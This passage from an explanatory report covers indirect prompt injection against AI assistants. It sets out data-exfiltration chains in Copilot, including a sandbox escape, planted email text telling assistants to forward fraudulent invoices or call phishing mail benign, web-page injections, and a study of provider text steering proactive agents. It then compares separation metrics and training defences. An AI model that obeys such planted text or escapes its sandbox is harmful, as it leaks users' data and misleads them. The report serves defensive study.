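| Links in generated files | Copilot saved a file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
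| Code sandbox | Copilot ran code that got past the sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data directly | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

Like the Teams service in EchoLeak, the Bing exit bypassed a list of permitted domains. Such a list controls where the browser sends its request, but not what a server on a permitted domain does next.

The second route for getting data out worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests, Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Closing the chat at the first sign of something odd would therefore not have stopped the leak.

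The safeguard in the third case was a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, where Copilot can write and run Python code. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got traffic out. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Lahav published ChatMate, which also involved an escape from Copilot's sandbox, on 6 August, while Cato was reporting its findings. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the code interpreter too, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

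In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so a monitor on the employee's machine could in principle have detected it. The routes that sent data out through files and the sandbox bypassed the browser. The security company Radware had shown in 2025 that data could also leave from a provider's own servers, using ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. After the user connected a Gmail account and asked the agent to research something in it, a planted email led the agent to open a web address containing private data. OpenAI's servers made that request, so monitors on the user's computer or the employer's network could not detect it.

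Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw within about seven weeks of the report and the other two in roughly 12 to 16 weeks. When the findings came out, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks, though customers would have had trouble noticing data that left from Microsoft's servers.

AI agents did part of the research. According to Antipov, they wrote test scenarios under the team's direction, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Attackers can presumably work the same way, which makes it less work to look for ways to get data out.

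### Closing exits one at a time

ReLeak began the same way as EchoLeak, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Cato concludes that there has been too little progress. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but its three working attack chains are good evidence.

Microsoft worked on what Copilot takes in as well as on the routes by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, and reported options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Those options limit what Copilot retrieves, so it may miss mail the employee needs. The model still obeyed planted text that reached it.

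It is practical to start with the routes by which data can leave, because engineers can fix faults there. A service that fetches any address it receives, for example, has an ordinary software fault that an engineer can correct. A model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions can't be patched the same way, because no single line of code causes it.

New features keep adding ways for data to get out. Faisal makes this point about displaying images, writing files and running code. At the time of EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email on its own, which is one reason Aim Labs had to work so hard to extract the data. Dana's assistant can send email, so an attacker would not need such a workaround.

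Still, defenders can stop the theft by breaking any one link. Taler says every part of the SearchLeak chain was necessary, and that without Bing's help, for example, the content security policy would have blocked the image. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A system that lacks any one of the three cannot suffer this kind of theft. If the exit probability in the formula is zero, the theft fails even when the model obeys every planted instruction, whereas a classifier that misses a few emails leaves some risk.

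A defender has to close every route by which data can leave, because an attacker needs only one. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, and SearchLeak used it to send data out a year later. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June 2026, yet the flaws that Cato reported from late July included another leak through Bing. Either the SearchLeak fix blocked a different step of the attack, or it closed only one of the ways to make Bing fetch an address.

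One-click attacks on Copilot also kept appearing. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported on CoSnitch, a memory-planting attack that used malicious links. Varonis had found that one too, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

Blocking the ways data can leave also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to mislead the victim rather than steal data. Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, for example, did its damage by altering figures in the company's own reports.

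### Proactive agents and the user's decision

An agent that makes unprompted suggestions gives this second kind of attacker more to exploit. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*. Their attacker is a provider, such as a company with something to sell, that can write only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The planted instructions make the agent use what it knows about the user's requirements and past experience on the provider's behalf, without passing any of that information on.

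The researchers wrote 144 test cases about shopping, travel, software and office decisions. Each had an invented user and three products with public descriptions. The provider's product always met the user's core requirements. It was the better choice in a third of the cases, involved real trade-offs in another third, and was weaker on quality and cost in the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models took turns as the user. The assistant could make one proposal, which the simulated user accepted or refused.

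The provider's text contained no steering in the neutral condition and three kinds of general instruction in the full attack: keep this product in focus, connect it to what you know about the user, and offer follow-up help such as a setup checklist. The table shows the share of cases in which six simulated users chose the provider's product, averaged over the users, in three existing test environments for proactive agents.

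| Environment | How the agent works | Neutral | Full attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Reads the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | Decides when to wake and what to look at | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | Retrieves memories of the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last two rows. The share rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. The attack was less effective when the product was the weaker choice, but it always had some effect.

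The personal connection accounted for much of the effect. With GPT-5 playing both parts in PARE, the user chose the product in 11.8% of neutral cases and in 43.8% when the instructions only kept the product in focus. Adding the personal connection raised the rate to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead of the personal connection lowered it from 43.8% to 34.0%, but combining all three raised it to 88.2%.

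Making the proposals longer had little effect. The researchers showed simulated users 43 of the impersonal proposals again, in several versions. Lengthening them from an average of 446 words to 970 raised acceptance from 55.8% to 60.5%. The personalised proposals, at 338 words, reached 90.7%. The users refused every proposal that described the wrong configuration for them, whatever its length.

A second experiment used conversations of up to five exchanges about requests such as attending an event or taking on unpaid duties. The agent supported the provider's goal in 92% of the attacked conversations, compared with 32% of the clean ones. The user gave full approval in 24% of the attacked conversations, up from 8% of the clean ones, but with 25 tasks that is an increase from two to six.

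Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weak evidence of how often real people would give in, because every user was a language model and every case was synthetic. They also did not test data theft, so the study has no success rate for an unattended agent that leaks a mailbox.

The attack in the study meets only part of the definition of zero-click. The provider's text enters the context without the user opening it or asking about it, as in EchoLeak, but the provider gains only if the user approves the product. Because that approval is an act directed at the attacker's content, the attack isn't strictly zero-click. The user can still refuse, but has to judge a recommendation built on their own private notes, with no sign that an outsider steered it. An agent with permission to buy without asking would remove that chance to refuse.

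## Attacks found in real mail and on real web pages

Nearly all the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. They show what an attacker could do, but not whether criminals use these attacks or whether anyone has lost money or data to them. Reports of demonstrations are easy to mistake for reports of crimes. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a planted email made the mail assistant Superhuman AI copy dozens of messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, into an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

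### Planted instructions in circulating mail

Most of the planted instructions that security companies find in real mail are meant for spam filters and other security tools, not for assistants like Dana's. Some email security products now use language models to judge whether a message is malicious, and attackers add hidden text to influence the verdict. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts made up almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing. An early example is a September 2025 email posing as a Booking.com invoice. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the email contained hidden text instructing any language model reading it to classify the message as benign.

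By October 2026, attackers were also writing emails for AI assistants to read. The security company Barracuda published its analysis of one such campaign on 7 October. Mascellino reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and that it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, with the password in the message, so a scanner could not easily inspect it. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

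The hidden instructions gave the attacker a second chance to deceive the recipient. If the recipient overlooked the email, the instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, which might persuade the recipient to open it. This could work even if the assistant had no tools and could only write summaries. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it described what the instructions could do without reporting that any assistant had followed them. It also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, which was to change a vendor's payment details.

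Barracuda had reported malicious prompts inside ordinary-looking emails more than a year earlier, in Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), so the idea was not new.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes in detail a more ambitious campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, who oversee a firm's accounts. The sender posed as the chief executive or co-founder of the recipient's firm, included a made-up chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

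The same emails contained invisible text instructing any assistant to forward the message, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company, so a rule against sending mail outside the company would not have stopped it. If the assistant had forwarded the message, the payments staff would have received the invoice from the controller's mailbox, which they had good reason to trust.

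Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting the message. Trent does not list forwarding among the outcomes or say whether the models had a tool for it, so the test does not show how often the fraud would work.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack on an assistant "direct" and an attack on a security filter "indirect". By NIST's definitions, both are indirect because the attacker is not the user. These unusual definitions affect comparisons between Sublime's figures and other people's.

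### Counting injections in mail

Planted emails are hard to count because the signs that give them away also appear in harmless mail. Microsoft (2026) searched mail for a kind of invisible character that researchers had used to hide instructions from people. At first the search picked up messages containing the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches were still harmless.

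On 9 February 2026, the daily count jumped from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million. It later reached 2.37 million, and it stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Microsoft looked at a sample and found offers of business loans. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. The sample contained no instructions to an AI, although the surge could easily have been mistaken for a huge wave of attacks on assistants.

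Even a message that seems to address a model can be ambiguous. In TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, the researcher who found prompt-like text in a phishing email says it could have been meaningless padding or a false trail.

Barracuda, Sublime and Microsoft all sell email protection, so they have a commercial reason to make the threat sound large. Their descriptions of particular emails are probably reliable, but their general statements about growth deserve more caution, especially when they give no counts. The companies also see only the mail that passes through their own systems and can report only what their detectors catch, so real attacks could be rarer or more common than the reports suggest.

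### Injections on the public web

Outsiders can search the web but not private mailboxes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) is the most systematic count of attacks on web pages. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), drawn from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

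They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched every page for them. Many matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, partly in groups of near-identical cases. The reviewers accepted a match if the text functioned as an instruction to a machine and rejected it if the text only discussed one. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they accepted 12,075. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one address in 124,000.

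The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones no page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help show what injections look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their phrases.

The injections had these aims, and one injection could have several:

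| Aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Produce random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect data | Do not reuse personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect bots | Include a certain word, to reveal that a machine is answering | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
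| Influence reputation | Praise a product or cite this page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Few of these are attacks on someone like Dana. In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections, and many seem to have been trying to keep out programs that copy their content. Visitors' comments accounted for 1.8%. Just over half of the full set were in HTTP headers, which are lines a server sends ahead of a page. Browsers don't display them, and an assistant that receives only the page's text would never read them.

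Google also searched Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion in the same month. It found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

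Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. The trend may be real, but one address in 124,000 is very few. Both studies probably undercount, though, because they looked for known phrases in an archive that leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. An assistant does not read pages at random, so one well-placed page may be enough for an attacker.

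Some real web injections are used for fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden instructions for an AI ad checker to approve it. Its report, *Fooling AI Agents*, calls this the first known real case of its kind, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

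### How often the web injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections the team had found. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of their runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized open models and closed commercial ones in 0.6%. Models followed the instruction 3.9% of the time when the software had reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they were given the page's HTML code. The researchers think the HTML helps because models can tell from it that the text was hidden.

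The plain-text figure may understate how often the model obeys instructions it receives. Reducing a page to text normally discards headers and comments, so some of those runs may have contained no instruction. The lowest rate, 0.2% for the server's complete response, is misleading because about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly on pages that were too long for the model.

In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German as instructed. A warning in the answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the attack.

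These rates are for the average injection on the web, which is often a prank not tuned to any particular model. The models were also only writing summaries and had no tools to misuse. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work if it came from a capable attacker, who would test the wording first.

### Criminal tools

Such testing may be getting easier. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools that criminals were advertising on closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was covering their development by August.

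The calendar tool puts its instructions in what looks like a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions tell an assistant that summarises the invitation to upload data to a place the attacker controls and then delete the instructions. This is similar to the Gemini calendar attack that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, but the tool makes it available to people who could not have designed it themselves.

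It isn't clear that the tools work. Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would read the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool had put it. The company calls the methods experimental and says it had not seen hidden email instructions used regularly or on a large scale. It argues that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. That is plausible, and fairly restrained for a company that sells email security. The Barracuda and Sublime campaigns came a few months later, but there is no public evidence that their senders used these tools.

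### Confirmed losses

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly traced a loss of money or data to an assistant following instructions in a planted email. To confirm such a loss, an investigator would have to show that the planted text reached the assistant, that it changed what the assistant did, and that this change caused the loss.

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of documented victims of prompt injection at a handful in May. Darktrace is another security company, so it would have had good reason to give a larger number if it had one.

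Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, in the largest recent theft involving an AI tool. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, and Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) both report the company's explanation, which includes fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. The harm is certain, but the theft would count here only if the AI tools turned out to have followed planted text, which is different from hackers breaking into them.

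The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because these losses would be hard to recognise. If Dana's assistant had sent her price emails to the supplier, the mail server would have recorded an ordinary message from her account, and she might never have looked for it. If the assistant had only called a fraudulent email urgent, there would be no sent message to find.

Invoice fraud is especially hard to trace to an assistant. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which someone posing as a chief executive asked accounts staff to pay nearly $50,000. Like Sublime's campaign, it used a fabricated invoice and a forged email thread, but it was aimed at people. When a firm pays such an invoice, the payment alone does not show whether an assistant played any part. Even if investigators find hidden instructions in the email, the visible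 text may have fooled an employee.

Some attacks also remove evidence. The calendar tool's instructions include deleting themselves, and EchoLeak told Copilot not to mention the email it had used.

An investigator with a record of everything the model read and every tool call it made could repeat the request with and without the planted text. They would have to do this many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A firm without these records may not notice the loss, and if it does, it will probably attribute it to ordinary fraud.

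## What distinguishes an instruction from data

Any defence against planted text needs a way to decide which text the assistant should obey. Dana's request for a summary is an instruction, while the week's mail should be data, which the assistant uses without obeying it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that engineers drew this line in other systems long ago. Processors can mark areas of memory as not executable, and database designers found remedies for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. The line is harder to draw in an inbox, because many emails ask for things and Dana wants the assistant to act on some of those requests.

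### Form, position and authority

There are three plausible ways to define an instruction:

- By form, it is any sentence that commands or requests something.
- By position, it is whatever text occupies a slot meant for instructions, such as the system prompt or the user's message. What the tools return is data.
- By authority, it is a command or request from someone who may direct this assistant, or from a source to which such a person has lent that right.

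Ordinary writing is full of commands that aren't meant for an assistant, such as a newsletter telling its readers to register for a conference. This is a problem for the most obvious test of an instruction, which is whether the text is phrased as a command. Filters that look for typical phrases rely on a similar test.

An attacker can also manipulate a model without giving it a command. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model has to decide whether a comment on a blog post is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that the comment is relevant and not spam. That is grammatically a statement, but it is meant to direct the model's answer. Dana's own requests can also be questions or statements, such as "What came in this week?" or "I need those replies by four."

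Position is easier to check, because the software places each piece of text. But relying on position fails when a stranger's words end up in the part of the input reserved for the user, as they did with the pasted productivity article and in OpenClaw's group chats. It also fails when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the data. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which people expect to respect the notes in a project's README file even though those notes arrive as tool output.

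Authority explains both kinds of case. A stranger wrote the last line of the pasted article, and the user didn't mean to pass it on as a request, so the assistant doesn't have to follow it. The assistant should follow the README file because the user wants it to. But the words alone don't show who has authority. "Please send me the price list" is an instruction if Dana writes it and only a request to consider if the supplier does. The assistant needs some other way to establish who wrote it, and attackers lie about who they are.

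### Requests in Dana's inbox

A good human secretary deals with this problem every day, so the secretary's behaviour is a useful check on the definitions. Here is how they classify five things that Dana's assistant might come across:

| Item | By form | By position | By authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager's email asking for a file | Instruction | Data | Instruction to the assistant only if Dana has agreed to that |
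| A checklist she says to follow step by step | Instruction | Data | Instruction, within the task she set |
| A supplier's "please reply by Friday" | Instruction | Data | Data |
| A false bank account number on an invoice | Data | Data | Data |
| A message that makes itself look urgent | Data | Data | Data |

Suppose the manager emails to ask for the current price file by noon. A good secretary would find the file and either send it or check with Dana, depending on how the office works. Neither form nor position can explain why the secretary treats this email differently from the supplier's planted sentence, since both ask for information about prices and both came in with the mail.

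The secretary is relying on an understanding with Dana. The manager's authority over Dana doesn't automatically extend to the people who work for her. If Dana has said that the manager can have any file on request, the secretary can send the file. If she hasn't, the secretary can still attach it to a draft for Dana to review and send, because Dana asked for drafts of any replies that are due.

Any such right belongs to the real manager, but anyone can type the manager's name. The invoices that Sublime Security found in October 2026 came from someone posing as the head of the recipient's firm. If a message that seemed to come from the manager asked for the file to be sent to an unfamiliar private address, a good secretary would phone the manager to check.

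Dana asks the assistant to register a new supplier by following a checklist in a shared folder. The checklist borrows its authority from her request, which covers only registering the supplier. A secretary would work through it without caring much who wrote it, but would stop at a step to forward Dana's contracts to an outside address. An assistant that went by position, treating everything in a document as data, could not do the job at all. If it instead went by form and followed anything phrased as an instruction, it would forward the contracts too.

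It can be hard to tell how far the borrowed authority goes, as with the items Zhao and colleagues planted in to-do lists. A secretary might also fail to notice an extra step that looked like part of registering a supplier.

Suppose a supplier emails Dana, "Please reply by Friday." Her secretary would tell her about the deadline and draft a reply, because she asked for drafts, but would not send it just because the supplier wanted an answer. Authority explains this well, since the secretary takes instructions from Dana and not from the supplier. Classifying the sentence as data because of its position in an email gives the same result, as long as the secretary still includes the deadline when summarizing the email.

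Zverev and colleagues show that a model can fail to separate instructions from data even without an attacker. They set up Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, as a simulated email client and told it to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, Daniel wrote about a team-building event and asked the recipient to confirm by reply, which was a reasonable request to make of that person. The model produced a call to the email function to send Daniel the confirmation.

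### Influence without an instruction

In the last two rows of the table, the text is data under all three definitions, but Dana can still come to harm.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to pay the week's invoices. One is from a supplier she knows. Someone has broken into the supplier's email and changed the bank account number on the invoice to their own. The invoice contains no command to the assistant, but the assistant can still send the money to the thief while following only Dana's instruction.

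A good secretary would notice the change and call the supplier on the number already in the files. None of the definitions explains this. The secretary doubts whether one email is good enough evidence of a fact, namely where the supplier banks. Dana's firm could make a rule that no email may change a supplier's bank details, which would help whether or not the email contained an instruction.

The urgent message is closer to the border between instruction and data. The sender writes in the subject line that an account will close today, hoping this will put the message at the top of the assistant's summary. A good secretary would report this as the sender's claim, and might add that the sender makes the same claim every week.

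Authority is part of what distinguishes an instruction from data. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to rank her email by urgency. Dana decides what counts as urgent for her, so a hidden line telling the assistant to call a message urgent, as in the emails Barracuda described, has no authority. But an attacker can leave out that line and invent a deadline. The assistant then ranks the email by urgency, as Dana asked, and gets the order wrong because it accepted the false deadline.

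OpenAI isn't quite consistent about whether misinformation counts as prompt injection. *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as harmful instructions hidden in ordinary content, but in its example of an agent that shares a user's bank statements, the attacker's email contains misinformation that tricks the model into finding them. The label probably matters less than the remedy, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in emails hasn't necessarily learned to doubt their claims.

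Content must have some influence on the assistant, since a summary that came out the same whatever the emails contained would be useless. In the experiment on shopping advice by Wang and colleagues, the provider combined directions to the agent with true facts about the product. The researchers argue that permission to publish content about a product doesn't include authority to direct the user's agent. Under that principle, the provider may not give the agent directions but may still describe the product as attractively as the facts allow, so the agent still has to judge the description.

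### How Anthropic and OpenAI state the rule

Both companies have adopted a version of the authority definition. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are currently Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude (roughly what OpenAI calls developers), and users. Other people's interests may matter to Claude, but those people have no authority to instruct it.

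Anthropic classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and says Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to do what its principals want. A secretary who reads "please reply by Friday" in an employer's mail treats it in much the same way.

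Anthropic also asks Claude to judge whether inputs are reliable. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of a low-quality website. This partly addresses the problem of the false account number, but an invoice from a known supplier's real mailbox looks reliable.

The same scheme applies when copies of Claude work together. If one copy hands out tasks to others, it is their operator or user, and what they send back is a conversational input. A rule like this would have covered the calendar attack on Gemini, where the event titles reached the central model through the calendar agent. The rule doesn't protect the other copies once planted text has misled the one in charge, because they receive the attacker's instructions as coming from a legitimate principal.

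OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives no authority to tool outputs, or to file attachments, images and quoted text in any message, even a developer's. If a user pastes someone else's text without quotation marks, the model should try to work out where that text starts and ends and treat it as quoted.

Someone higher up can give such material authority over some parts of the assistant's behavior but not others. In one example, a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but to ignore anything in them that affects the substance of its answers. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of every answer and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should include the thank-you line but refuse free shipping.

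Delegation can also be implicit, as with the README file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date this clarification to October 2025, and the company lists no change to the rule in its notes on the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. When a tool's output contains instructions, the model should respond in one of four ways:

- Ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
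- Follow instructions that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk.
- Ask first if the user might intend them but they could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the answer.

OpenAI applies this kind of caution to a case in which a user tells the assistant to carry out the security updates on a company wiki page. An attacker has added steps to the page that switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The user did delegate authority to the page, but the assistant should still ask before doing anything, because an IT department would not normally want those steps. The assistant should also consider where a file came from. Project notes in the folder the user is working in deserve more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

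This leaves a lot to the model's judgement, and an attacker can tailor requests to it. The supplier's request for Dana's price emails has little to do with a delivery date, so a model that followed the rules would probably ignore it. A request for last month's delivery schedule would look much more like something Dana intended. Removing implicit delegation would close this gap, but the coding assistant would then need explicit permission to follow each project's notes.

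Anthropic and OpenAI describe delegation differently. In its passages on conversational inputs, Anthropic leaves all authority with the principals and treats the text as evidence of what they want. OpenAI lets principals give the text authority. For Dana's checklist, the result should be about the same, because the assistant has to work out what she wanted done in either case.

These are descriptions of intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the specification to describe how its models should behave up to three months in the future, and that training can never cover every situation. A developer who wants to know how well a particular model separates instructions from data has to measure it.

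### The separation score

Zverev and colleagues proposed the measure that researchers often use. They treat a language model *g* as a function with two inputs, a task prompt *s* and some data *d*, that gives a probability to every possible output. They then take a probe *x*, a short extra request, and add it to one input or the other. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))],

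where *D* measures how different two sets of output probabilities are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that simply joins its two inputs together behaves the same way in both cases and scores zero. A model that acts on the probe only when it is part of the task gets a high score.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there are too many possible outputs and many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. So the researchers look for a *witness*, a word that almost certainly appears if the model obeys the probe and almost never otherwise. In one test, the task is to decide whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has obeyed the probe.

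The practical score is a simple fraction. Out of all the probes the model obeys in the instruction slot, it is the share that the model does not obey in the data slot. Suppose a tester tries 100 probes:

1. With the probes in the instruction slot, the model obeys 80.
2. With the same probes in the data slot, it obeys 20 of those 80.
3. It has therefore separated 60 of the 80, and its score is 60/80 = 75%.

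The calculation excludes the 20 probes that the model did not obey as instructions. The paper accounts for them in a separate utility score, which here is 80/100 = 80%. Both scores are necessary because a model that obeyed only ten of the 100 probes as instructions, and one of those ten as data, would have a separation score of 90% but be almost useless.

Their test set contains 9,160 items built from 30 kinds of task and 100 handwritten probes, worded with varying insistence. Nine models, all now well out of date, had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% without any special preparation. The best score came from Gemma-2B, a small Google model that followed only 36.7% of the probes even when they were given as instructions. GPT-4 followed 83.3% of them as instructions but had a separation score of 20.8%. The researchers suspect that larger models did worse because they were better at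 doing two tasks at once.

Those scores may slightly understate how well the models separate instructions from data. None of the nine had a separate input for data, so the researchers put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They acknowledge that this is a problem, because models learn to obey user messages. The measure has remained useful longer than the results, and *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to how models are built, uses it as its main test.

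The score does not measure whether an assistant like Dana's can follow instructions in the data when its user wants it to. It uses the position definition, in which the slot alone decides whether the model should obey. The probes are unrelated to the task, and no user has asked the model to follow them. A model that never acted on anything in the data slot could therefore score 100% and still be unable to work through Dana's checklist.

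The probes are also harmless questions, each asked once to a model with no tools. They measure how readily a model answers questions it finds in the text it reads, but not how well it resists a determined attacker.

The score doesn't measure whether false facts mislead the model. The witness shows whether the model answered an extra question, and an account number on an invoice isn't a question, so a model with a perfect score could still pay the thief.

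## Training and prompting models to ignore instructions in data

Developers can mark outsiders' text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore instructions in such text, or have a second program screen it. None of these methods is certain to work, because an instruction in the text can still reach a model that is able to obey it. They only change how often the model obeys, so much of the disagreement is about how to measure that rate.

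### Marking outsiders' text

The simplest method changes only the prompt. The software puts a delimiter, a string of characters, before and after each email, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between the delimiters. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can write it into the email, so that the rest of the message seems to come from someone else. The delimiter is harder to guess if the software picks a random one for each request.

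Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) developed this idea in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Besides delimiters, they tried encoding the whole text, which only the most capable models of the time could read reliably, and datamarking, which spreads the mark through the text. In Dana's case datamarking would go like this:

1. The mail tool returns the supplier's message.
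2. The software replaces every space in it with an unusual character.
3. The system prompt explains that text containing this character came from outside, and that the model may use it but must not obey it.
4. The model reads the marked message and writes its summary.

Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2% on OpenAI's models of that period, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks that had not been redesigned to get past the marks. Like role labels, the marks work only if the model acts on the explanation in the system prompt.

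### Training on roles and planted examples

Training can make a model more likely to act on such an explanation. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed ranking the system message above the user's message and both above tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to satisfy all of them. They also trained the model to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranking instruction when that instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one.

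The training treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by up to 63%, and the model also did better against kinds of attack it had not been trained on. But the rule for tool results is stricter than OpenAI's later *Model Spec* and would rule out tasks like Dana's checklist.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) combined marking with training. Their software separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. They trained the model on ordinary pairs of questions and answers, adding an unrelated instruction to the data in some of them and keeping the original answer as the correct one. Handwritten attacks then mostly failed, but attacks that a computer had optimised by trying many token changes and keeping the ones that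 helped still often worked.

A model trained this way sees only good answers. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) also showed it the bad ones, using preference training:

1. Take a task and some data, and plant an instruction in the data.
2. Write a good answer, which does the task, and a bad answer, which obeys the planted instruction.
3. Train the model to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

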